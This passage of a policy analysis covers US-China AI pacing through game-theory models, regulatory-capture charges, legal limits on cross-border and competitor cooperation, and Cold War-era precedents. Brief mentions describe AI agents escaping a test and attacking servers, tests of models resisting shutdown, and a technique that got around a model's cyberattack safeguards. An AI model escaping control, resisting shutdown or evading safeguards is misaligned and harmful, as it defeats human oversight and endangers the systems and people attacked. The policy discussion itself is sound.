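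Fear of accidents and a desire for relief from competition are the hardest two motives to tell apart, because either could lead a company to propose that everyone slow down together. They differ in what a company does when its rivals refuse. Anthropic admitted outside evaluators before any law required it, and OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns, which suggests fear of accidents. Both companies had also weakened their promises to pause alone, which suggests a desire for relief from competition. Most likely, the companies do fear accidents and will take moderately burdensome precautions alone, but want their rivals to join them in the very burdensome ones.

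### When trust is enough

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when talk would help two sides in this position. Suppose each side must decide whether to pace or race without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are one side's payoffs, and the other side faces the same game. Only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter.

| | The other side paces | The other side races |
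|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side paces. Pacing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

A side that puts the chance that the other will pace at 0.5 will race, because racing is worth 2.5 and pacing only 2. If a conversation raises its estimate to 0.7, pacing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so it will pace instead, even though the technology and the prize are the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes: both sides pace, or both race. Each side would prefer that both pace, but will race if it doubts the other.

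Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the loser. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a side that is certain the other will pace does better by racing (5 against 4), so more trust would not lead either side to pace.

Researchers disagree about which model from game theory fits the AI race between the United States and China. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how two countries can get stuck accelerating when each values coming first more than it fears the risks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the dangers of a race to superintelligence are so great that the two countries face a trust dilemma instead.

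In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the answer depends on how bad each country thinks losing control of AI would be. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe. For two evenly matched countries, with a winner-takes-all prize and little doubt that superintelligence is possible, the model's formulas give a trust dilemma if losing control would be between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Below that range both countries race, and above it both pause whatever the other does.

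Talk can therefore work in a second way, by changing what a side believes about the danger. If a laboratory shows Chinese scientists how its agents escaped a test, the scientists may see less value in racing alone, even if the laboratory promises nothing. A frontier developer has more to offer here than a diplomat because it has the evidence.

The same formulas cast doubt on Anthropic's argument that a larger lead would make an agreement easier. As the gap widens, the leader becomes more willing to pause but the follower becomes less willing. With the other assumptions unchanged, the follower's threshold for joining a pause rises from 1.6 towards 4.2. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies the model to Amodei's September essay and concludes that a trailing country stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

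### What detection adds

Suppose again that racing alone yields 5, but the other side detects it with probability *q* and can then impose a penalty of 4. Racing alone now yields 5 − 4*q* on average. At *q* = 0.5 it yields 3, so the game is the same as the first one. In general, pacing is worth choosing if *p* is at least 2/(1 + 4*q*).

| Chance of detection | Average payoff from racing alone | Trust needed to choose pacing |
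|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No level is enough |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 (certainty) |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Detection and trust can partly replace each other. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could make cooperation possible even if it is far from perfect, and that it may mainly serve to establish some initial trust. The table supports this only if detection leads to a real penalty, because *q* makes no difference when the injured side would do nothing.

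Monitoring also costs money, and it can become less useful over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries keep adding computing power. A country that cheats late in the pause can catch up faster than one that cheats early, so the other country has less time to respond and must monitor more closely. In the paper's main example, a voluntary agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The inputs are illustrative, so the direction of these effects matters more than the exact durations.

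### Cheap talk and Aumann's objection

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. Most of what company staff say in unofficial meetings is cheap talk. Such messages should have no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, but they seem more likely to work in the trust dilemma. There, a side that expects the other to believe its promise to pace has good reason to keep it, because its payoff is 4 if both sides pace and only 3 if it betrays the other.

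The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that this is not enough. In the first game, a side that intends to race still gains by persuading the other to pace, because it gets 3 instead of 2, so it will urge cooperation too. If honest and dishonest players send the same message, the listener learns nothing from it. The objection fits the AI case closely, because OpenAI would like Alibaba to slow down whether or not OpenAI plans to slow down itself, and Chinese officials know this.

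Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally produces good outcomes and the view that it is never credible. They suspect that players in Aumann's example would manage to cooperate. Farrell had earlier suggested that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player decides what to do before choosing its message, but less clearly so if the player speaks first.

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested this on students in Barcelona. One of his games has the same threshold of 2/3 as the game above. Without messages, both players cooperated in 21% of rounds. When one player first sent a written statement of intent, this rose to 84%. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but both players cooperated in only 2 of 90 rounds. In another version of the experiment, senders had to choose their action before writing the message,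 and the results were much closer to Aumann's prediction.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. Agreements in their experiment were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate regardless of its own plans. By Charness's figures for that game, players announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. One of Charness's other games required just as much trust, yet messages worked far better there. The form of communication may explain the difference, since only one player sent messages in Charness's experiment and both did in Clark, Kay and Sefton's.

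The experiments suggest that talk helps most when the speakers have not yet decided what to do, though students playing anonymously for about $10 are a poor model of two governments. Both governments have already rejected pacing, so either would have to contradict its public position to promise it.

Detection can also meet Aumann's objection. If *q* is above 0.75 in the game with a penalty, the payoff from racing alone falls below 2, the payoff when both race. A side that meant to race would then prefer the other to race as well, so it would have no reason to promise falsely to pace. That makes an offer to pace believable even though it is only talk.

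The other answer is to back the message with an action that would hurt a company with something to hide. Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators employee-like access is more informative than a speech for this reason. It does less to reassure Beijing, which did not choose the evaluators and may not believe them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists verifying claims about AI systems among the technical problems that researchers must still solve before countries can prove such claims to each other.

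### Companies are not the players

The game's main gap is that it has only two players, while companies do not control their governments. Abraham and colleagues state that they assume countries guide the choices and that they leave out firms' tactics. Roussel and colleagues also treat each nation as one rational actor, but acknowledge that elections and other domestic contests can pull policy away from the national interest.

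A single company's promise can have only a limited effect. Suppose there are five leading American laboratories, and China will regard the United States as racing if any one of them does. If each laboratory would independently pace with probability 0.9, the chance that all five do so is only 0.59, which is below the threshold of 2/3. A completely sincere assurance from Anthropic would raise its own probability to 1 and the chance that all five pace to 0.66, still just below the threshold. A law that bound all five could raise that chance much further.

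Companies also have their own payoffs. Joint pacing might be the best result for both countries but bad for Nvidia, which sells chips for training runs. And companies cannot impose the penalty in the game. OpenAI could resume its research if it caught DeepSeek cheating, but only a government could respond with sanctions or export controls.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over regulation that the rules protect established firms instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In reply, The New Indian Express cites Stigler, on whose account companies seek regulation that would drive other companies out of business.

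David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has made this charge against Anthropic for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan collection of his statements. In August 2026 he called the proposed testing regime a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where American drivers queue for licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China accepted no such limits. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) responds that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

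Sacks answered Amodei's September essay by telling him and Altman to go ahead and slow down. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that their companies set the frontier, so they didn't need anyone's permission. He told them to stop pretending that they needed an antitrust exemption to form a "cartel", or an approval process that would override product liability. He also argued that they had commercial reasons to be cautious, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge claims and customers prefer predictable models. If he is right, a company could cancel a release for commercial reasons, so even a cancellation is weak evidence that it fears catastrophe.

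Critics offer several kinds of evidence:

- **Antitrust.** Amodei wrote that it would help, for antitrust reasons, if the government mediated or at least enabled discussions between companies about pacing. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) regards this as the strongest evidence for Sacks's case.
- **Costs.** The same article argues that a large company absorbs the fixed cost of an audit more easily than a start-up. It adds that Amodei's essay leaves out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more.
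- **Evaluators.** METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Open Philanthropy partly funds it, and that the funder's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.
- **Timing.** Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, who wants regulation, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down.

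Amodei had already replied to the general charge in August, saying that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Amodei also said that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would restrain the very best models but not those catching up, including open-weight models.

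The company's June proposal for federal law supports his point. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That would exempt a new start-up but include larger challengers such as Meta. The proposal would also let a government agency block a model that posed unacceptable risk. The companies that already employ the most safety staff would probably find it easiest to cope with that power.

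The evidence counts against the claim that Anthropic wants rules to crush start-ups. It counts less against the charge of a cartel, because the leading companies would all save money if they agreed to race less hard. But they would also lose ground to exempt competitors unless someone held those competitors back too. Anthropic does not ask for such restraints at home, but it does ask for chip controls and action against distillation abroad, so the self-interested reading is strongest on China.

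The links between METR and Anthropic are a reason to worry that an evaluator might be too gentle with the company, but they are not evidence that audits would keep competitors out. Such links are a reason to let someone other than the company choose the evaluators.

Sacks told the two companies simply to agree not to build superintelligence, but an agreement between competitors raises an antitrust question. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Sacks's claim that the leaders have room to slow down is better supported. In Gan's example, a leader with a six-month head start stays ahead for 12 months after it stops completely, because the follower has less and less to copy. This helps American laboratories as a group against China, but not OpenAI if Anthropic is only weeks behind.

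Liability may offer a practical test of whether a company mainly fears accidents, since such a company should be able to accept both audits and liability. Strict European product-liability rules for AI start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A company that backs audits while lobbying to weaken liability would give Sacks better evidence than he has now.

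### Why governments might welcome or resent company channels

Governments need what the companies know. On 14 September Trump wrote that his presidency was the only guardrail AI needed. The next day the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the commerce secretary held a video call about AI safety with Tom Brown, a senior Anthropic executive, although the Pentagon was still blacklisting the company. Axios had reported in July that administration officials admitted privately that they could not leave AI entirely alone.

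A company can also ask a foreign expert a question that would look like an offer if a diplomat asked it, and do so without committing its government. Beijing has an extra reason to welcome American executives because they may go home and argue against restrictions.

The resentment has equally practical causes. Washington may want concessions in return for American restraint, and Beijing has less reason to make them if a company offers that restraint freely. A company may also give Beijing the impression that American policy is softer than it is, or seek abroad the rules that the US president has refused at home.

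Farrell and Gibbons (1989) show in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second listener can either keep a speaker honest or damage the speaker's relationship with the first listener. Amodei's public support for export controls has both effects. Beijing can compare what he tells it with what he tells Washington, which makes it harder for him to mislead either, but his support for the controls also reminds Chinese officials that he wants China to stay behind in AI.

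A company's quarrels with its own government have a similarly mixed effect. Since Trump dismissed pacing and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Chinese officials have less reason to suspect that Amodei is speaking for Washington when he proposes restraint, but also less reason to think Washington would honour anything he proposed.

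## Legal limits on what companies may discuss and share

Amodei wants China to join a slowdown that the US president has rejected. An American who pursued that goal in talks with Chinese officials could in theory violate the Logan Act of 1799. In practice, export controls and antitrust law restrict American companies far more, and Chinese participants must also follow China's secrecy and data laws.

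### The Logan Act

George Logan, a doctor and opposition politician, travelled to France during a conflict between France and the United States and tried to reduce tensions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) explains that Congress responded by trying to make such "private diplomacy" a crime. The Act applies to American citizens who deal with a foreign government or its agents without authority from the US government, and who intend either to influence that foreign government in a dispute with the United States or "to defeat the measures of the United States". The penalty is a fine, up to three years in prison or both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* (2015).

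People discussing AI safety usually lack that intent. A researcher who explains a test to a Chinese scientist is not trying to influence a dispute, and the scientist may not be an agent of the government. An executive who offered China's commerce ministry a settlement of the dispute over distillation would come much closer to what the Act prohibits. The Act does not cover foreign citizens, including many researchers at American laboratories.

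Only two people have ever faced charges under the Logan Act: a Kentucky farmer who wrote a newspaper article in 1803 and a man who wrote to the president of Mexico half a century later. Neither was convicted, and *Logan Act Nonenforcement* (2018) finds no indictment since 1852. In 1964 a federal court called the Act's key terms vague but did not strike them down, and modern free-speech law would make a conviction even harder. Politicians still accuse one another of breaking the Act, and an AI executive who negotiated with Beijing could expect the same accusation but probably not a trial.

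### Foreign-agent registration

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires disclosure but does not forbid contact. People must register with the Justice Department if, at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, they carry out political activities in the United States or represent the principal before American officials. The principal can be a foreign government or company. The Act exempts scientific and academic work, ordinary trade, and some lobbyists for foreign companies who have registered under the general lobbying law.

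A laboratory does not have to register for listening to a Chinese delegation. Nvidia's call with US agencies is a harder case, because its lawyer explained Chinese companies' edits and so presented foreign views to officials. Nvidia could argue that it requested the edits to protect its own sales, and that a Commerce Department official requested the call. Its position would be weaker if Alibaba had asked it to lobby. The exemption for lobbyists would not apply if the Chinese government were the main beneficiary.

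### When information is an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover information as well as goods. They define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A company can export technology just by explaining it aloud. Revealing it to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. When Concordia's delegation visited OpenAI in San Francisco, OpenAI's staff therefore had to be about as careful with technical details as they would have been in Beijing.

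Whether an export needs a licence depends on the information, the recipient and the use. Most AI research is not on the control list. The Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Companies can usually send unlisted technology to China without a licence, but they need one if the recipient is on the Entity List or the technology is for military-intelligence purposes.

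Three exclusions matter for safety work:

- **Published information.** The regulations do not apply to material that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, such as a journal article or a web page. An unofficial dialogue is a closed meeting, so describing a result there does not publish it.
- **Fundamental research.** Scientists may share research that they intend to publish, provided they have accepted no restrictions on it for commercial or security reasons.
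- **Standards work.** Companies may give less sensitive technology to organisations on the Entity List while they develop a standard that they intend to publish.

Separate rules bar Americans from knowingly supporting Chinese military intelligence or the development of weapons of mass destruction, even with information that is otherwise free of controls. An American may send a published paper to a Chinese university, for example, but may not privately coach a military-intelligence unit in how to apply it.

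### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied these regulations to an AI model for the first time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by the company, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to fewer customers. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

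The government feared that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find too.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the department might treat as an export. The model's weights fit the rules best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Particular answers from the model might count as technology if they explained how to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Access to the running model is the most doubtful candidate, because export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of American software.

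Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that access counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing weights or source code. The department could respond that access makes distillation possible, but the rules on deemed exports leave out compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The article suggests that Fable might also qualify for the exclusion for published material because it was widely available, which seems less convincing because the public could use Fable but not copy it.

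The department eased the order on 26 June and withdrew it four days later. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. The withdrawal did not settle whether access counts as an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access, which is mainly relevant to rented computing power. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that, as of late November, only the House had passed it.

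Anthropic had chosen to refuse the Singapore request for Mythos, but for 18 days in June the order would have required it to refuse. The department issued the order in a confidential letter that took effect immediately. An American company cannot safely promise a Chinese partner continued access to anything, because the US government can withdraw permission within hours.

### What Chinese participants may say

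Chinese law gives officials wide discretion over what data leaves the country. Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and related rules, companies need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Rules from 2024 made ordinary exchanges easier by exempting data produced in academic cooperation from this assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. Under the same rules, a company need not treat data as important unless the authorities have told it to or have publicly classified the data as important.

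Article 36 of the same law is stricter and bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. If DeepSeek wanted to rebut the distillation charge by giving such data to the FBI, it would first need the Chinese government's approval.

Secrecy law affects the scholars who attend most unofficial talks. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers some scientific and technological matters. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are less sensitive but could still cause harm if leaked. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extends beyond secrets to other documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. An American may ask a state laboratory how well its model writes attack code out of concern for safety, but an investigator could see the question as intelligence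 gathering, and the Chinese scientist who answers it is at greater risk than the American.

China also restricts technology exports. A government catalogue has included some AI technologies since 2020, and the Export Control Law applies when a Chinese citizen gives controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside China. These rules and the Manus decision rest on the same principle, that the state may keep Chinese-made technology in the country.

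Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". American officials often cite it as proof that any Chinese company can be made to spy. Chinese officials deny that the law requires spying abroad, and Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect people's rights. But a Chinese institute would have little chance of successfully challenging a state demand in court. An American laboratory should assume that the Chinese state can obtain anything it gives the institute, even if the institute's scientists are sincere.

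### Countermeasures against foreign companies

A company can also break Chinese law by obeying American law. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets those harmed sue. The government can freeze the assets of the people and organisations it targets, refuse them visas and ban business with them. In October 2025 the commerce ministry added TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, to a separate "unreliable entity list" and barred Chinese organisations from giving the firm data.

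A ban like the one on TechInsights would cost Anthropic or OpenAI little business, but it would stop Chinese institutes from working with them, including on safety.

### Four things a laboratory might share

Suppose an American laboratory wants to give four things to a Chinese institute that is not on the Entity List and does no known military work.

| Item | American law | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
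| A published safety paper | Allowed | Allowed |
| An unpublished test for a dangerous capability | Often allowed; needs a licence if it contains controlled technology | The institute may receive it; unclear how much it may say about the results |
| A warning about a live incident | Basic facts allowed; unclear if it explains the method of attack | The institute may receive it; the maker of a flawed product may have to report the flaw |
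| Access to a restricted model | Needs a licence while an order like June's is in force; otherwise unclear | Data and secrecy rules apply to every prompt |

Whether the laboratory needs a licence to share a test depends on what the test contains. Questions that check whether a model resists being switched off are unlikely to contain controlled technology, but a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might include laboratory methods on the control list. If the institute were on the Entity List, as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is, the laboratory would generally need a licence even for a harmless test. The laboratory could avoid these restrictions by publishing the test, but developers everywhere could then train their models to pass it.

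The warning is the most urgent item to share, and American law is fairly permissive about it. News that agents have escaped and are attacking a certain type of server is hardly "technology" under export controls. The controls on hacking tools also contain an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, as long as the information goes to the people responsible for fixing the problem. An institute that studies AI policy may not qualify, so the laboratory would be safer sending technical details to the company whose systems are under attack.

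Under Chinese rules from 2021, that company would have to report a flaw in its own product to the industry ministry within two days. The same rules forbid giving an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. If the institute found a similar flaw in OpenAI's software, it could tell OpenAI but not Anthropic. An official incident channel could avoid this restriction because the two governments would exchange the information themselves.

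Access is the least likely of the four. Even without an order in force, the laboratory would have to rule out military-intelligence use, and Anthropic's own policy would forbid it. Every prompt the institute typed would also leave China, and a prompt that contained important data or a state secret could break the law.

### Antitrust and joint pacing

Secrecy and export laws restrict what an American company may tell Chinese counterparts, while antitrust law restricts the agreements it may make with American rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms under the rule of reason, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering any justification, including a bare agreement between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement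 of this kind.

A safety motive might not help companies even under the rule of reason. In 1978 engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI companies could argue that catastrophic risks to outsiders make their case different. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further and contends that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

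The design of a pause affects the legal risk. A company that slows down alone has made no agreement with a competitor. Separate contracts with a common auditor, who would trigger the pauses, are easier to defend than a direct pact. But a pause that outsiders can trust needs firm commitments, notices, inspections and consequences for cheating, and Felstead points out that the same features would prove an agreement in court. Strengthening them to reassure Beijing would therefore give a plaintiff in the United States more evidence.

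In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remarks on antitrust and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane also told reporters the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Discussions alone are not an agreement, and the executives who endorsed the same essay could have done so independently. But successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so the companies' lawyers have reason to worry about even a weak case.

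A pause that included Chinese companies would also have to comply with Chinese competition law. Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors to agree to restrict the development of new technology or products. Article 20 allows exceptions, including for agreements in the public interest, but the companies must show that they qualify. A pact between DeepSeek and OpenAI would therefore need at least tacit approval from both the Chinese and US governments.

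### Proposed exemptions

The main American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in July. It would create two exemptions from antitrust law. The first would let companies share information or help one another with AI risks listed in the bill, such as biological weapons, loss of control and dangerous self-improvement. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they told the Justice Department beforehand.

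Companies would have to prove that they acted almost entirely for security reasons. That could be hard for laboratories that would also save money by slowing down. The department could still ask a court to stop a joint delay that was likely to make the risks worse.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for the proposal, which its authors helped develop. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The article suggests that American companies could also jointly limit early access to their new models, so that Chinese laboratories could not distill whichever one was easiest to reach.

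The bill would more clearly help American companies act against Chinese laboratories than cooperate with them. The first risk it lists is theft, distillation or weaponisation by a "covered nation", a group that includes China. Its definition of the organisations that could use the exemption comes from a 2015 cybersecurity law and excludes foreign powers. A state-run Chinese institute would probably be ineligible, while a private company such as DeepSeek might qualify. The bill would not change export controls, so a company could be free to share a test under antitrust law and still need a licence to send it to China.

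Critics think an antitrust exemption is unnecessary or even harmful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their views. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the law already permits legitimate safety work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

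The critics' argument is stronger for sharing information than for pausing. In 2014 the enforcement agencies announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, and they could say the same about information on AI incidents. An agreement to slow development together is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids. The bill would also withhold companies' notices of a joint delay from the public. This could protect sensitive details, but it would make a cartel harder to detect and prevent the Chinese government from reading the notices.

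One narrower option is advance review of a proposed agreement by the Justice Department, whose current antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Such reviews often take months, and neither they nor new guidance would prevent private lawsuits. Another option is to amend a law on joint research that currently excludes agreements to restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests extending that law to cover temporary limits on output tied to a specific danger.

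Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at defined danger levels. Companies that obeyed such a law would not be conspiring, and American negotiators could show it to Beijing. The companies would also no longer be the ones deciding to pause, which would answer much of the objection about cartels.

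## Earlier cases of industry cooperation across rival blocs

The law tightly limits how AI companies can cooperate with foreign rivals, but other industries have cooperated on subjects that their governments considered sensitive. Soviet nuclear operators let Western engineers into their plants in the last years of the Cold War. Chemical companies helped write the rules under which international inspectors visit their factories.

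In each of the six cases below, companies or private experts offered governments something the governments lacked. The cases differ in how governments used it, why anyone trusted it and where it fell short. Some of the political divides were shallower than the one between the United States and China. DuPont's main opponents over the ozone layer were chemical companies in allied European countries, and Microsoft's cybersecurity pledge attracted no Chinese or Russian companies when it began.

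### Pugwash and Dartmouth

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting, and the series that followed took the village's name. In 1960 Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, started a second series at Dartmouth College with President Dwight Eisenhower's encouragement. It brought in writers, business people and former officials as well as scholars.

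Both were Track 2 talks, although nobody used the term yet. Participants could work on an idea before either government was ready to propose it. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would detect underground nuclear tests without foreign staff. Nikita Khrushchev offered President John F. Kennedy such stations that December. But the two governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections to add, and their 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

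The Dartmouth group was in Massachusetts during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and decided to continue meeting. Cousins later carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev about the test ban. He was useful because both leaders were willing to receive him, and neither had to admit to making an offer.

Pugwash may also have changed minds more slowly. American scientists argued at its meetings in the 1960s that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with defending their cities, yet in 1972 they signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. Missile defence was also expensive and unreliable, so the scientists' arguments were at most part of the reason.

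Soviet delegates needed official approval to travel, as some Chinese AI specialists do today. Western officials therefore suspected Pugwash of spreading Soviet propaganda. But this control also made the meetings worthwhile, because Soviet officials were likely to hear what the Americans had said. The main weakness of both series was that participants could only make arguments and had no power to reduce an arsenal or open a factory.

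### Chemical companies and the weapons ban

Pugwash held workshops on chemical weapons from 1974, according to Trapp (2012) in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Participants visited chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s, and in the Netherlands and East Germany during the treaty negotiations of the 1980s. Diplomats could use these meetings to explore questions that were not yet ready for formal talks.

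The hardest question was how to show that an ordinary factory was not secretly making nerve agents. In 1970 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute began hosting Eastern and Western experts who studied phosphorus accounting. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, so an inspector could in principle compare the amount entering a plant with the amount in its legitimate products and ask about any shortfall. In 1991 the institute and Pugwash published a study of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and dyes and a precursor of mustard gas.

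Chemical companies knew things that diplomats did not, such as which records a plant keeps and which parts of a process would reveal a trade secret. From the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections at plants in their own countries to test whether the draft rules would work. At a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in 1989, the world's chemical industry declared its full support for a ban on chemical weapons. Trapp considers support from industry and civil society critical to ratification in many countries.

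Trade secrets were the main obstacle. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspectors could not gather enough information to verify compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention without some risk to valuable secrets, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), the industry's world body, said in *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a statement to a 2008 review conference, that it had helped shape the treaty's annex on confidentiality. ICCA reported no major problems with how inspectors had handled secrets, but warned that computerised control rooms displayed a great deal of sensitive data.

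The companies also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join. The treaty bans trade in its second category of chemicals, which have some commercial uses, with non-members, so a company in a country that stayed out would lose customers. American chemical manufacturers urged the Senate to ratify, which it did by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, a few days before the treaty took effect.

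By supporting the ban, the companies accepted paperwork and inspections but lost hardly any sales, because the chemicals under the strictest controls have very few commercial uses. Nobody had to take the companies' word that they were complying, because the treaty requires governments to pass laws against chemical weapons and gives an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the right to inspect.

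The governments were slower than the companies to do their part. In 2008, ICCA complained that more than half of the member states had not yet passed the necessary laws and regulations, and that those with rules applied them inconsistently. It also insisted that routine inspections were for building confidence, and that governments should pursue suspected violations with a "challenge inspection", which one state can demand of another. This position protects companies from more intrusive routine visits, but it relies on a procedure that no government used in the treaty's first 25 years, even though Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

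### DuPont and the ozone layer

The ozone treaty, by contrast, threatened a product that companies were selling. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why DuPont resisted regulation for a decade and then supported it.

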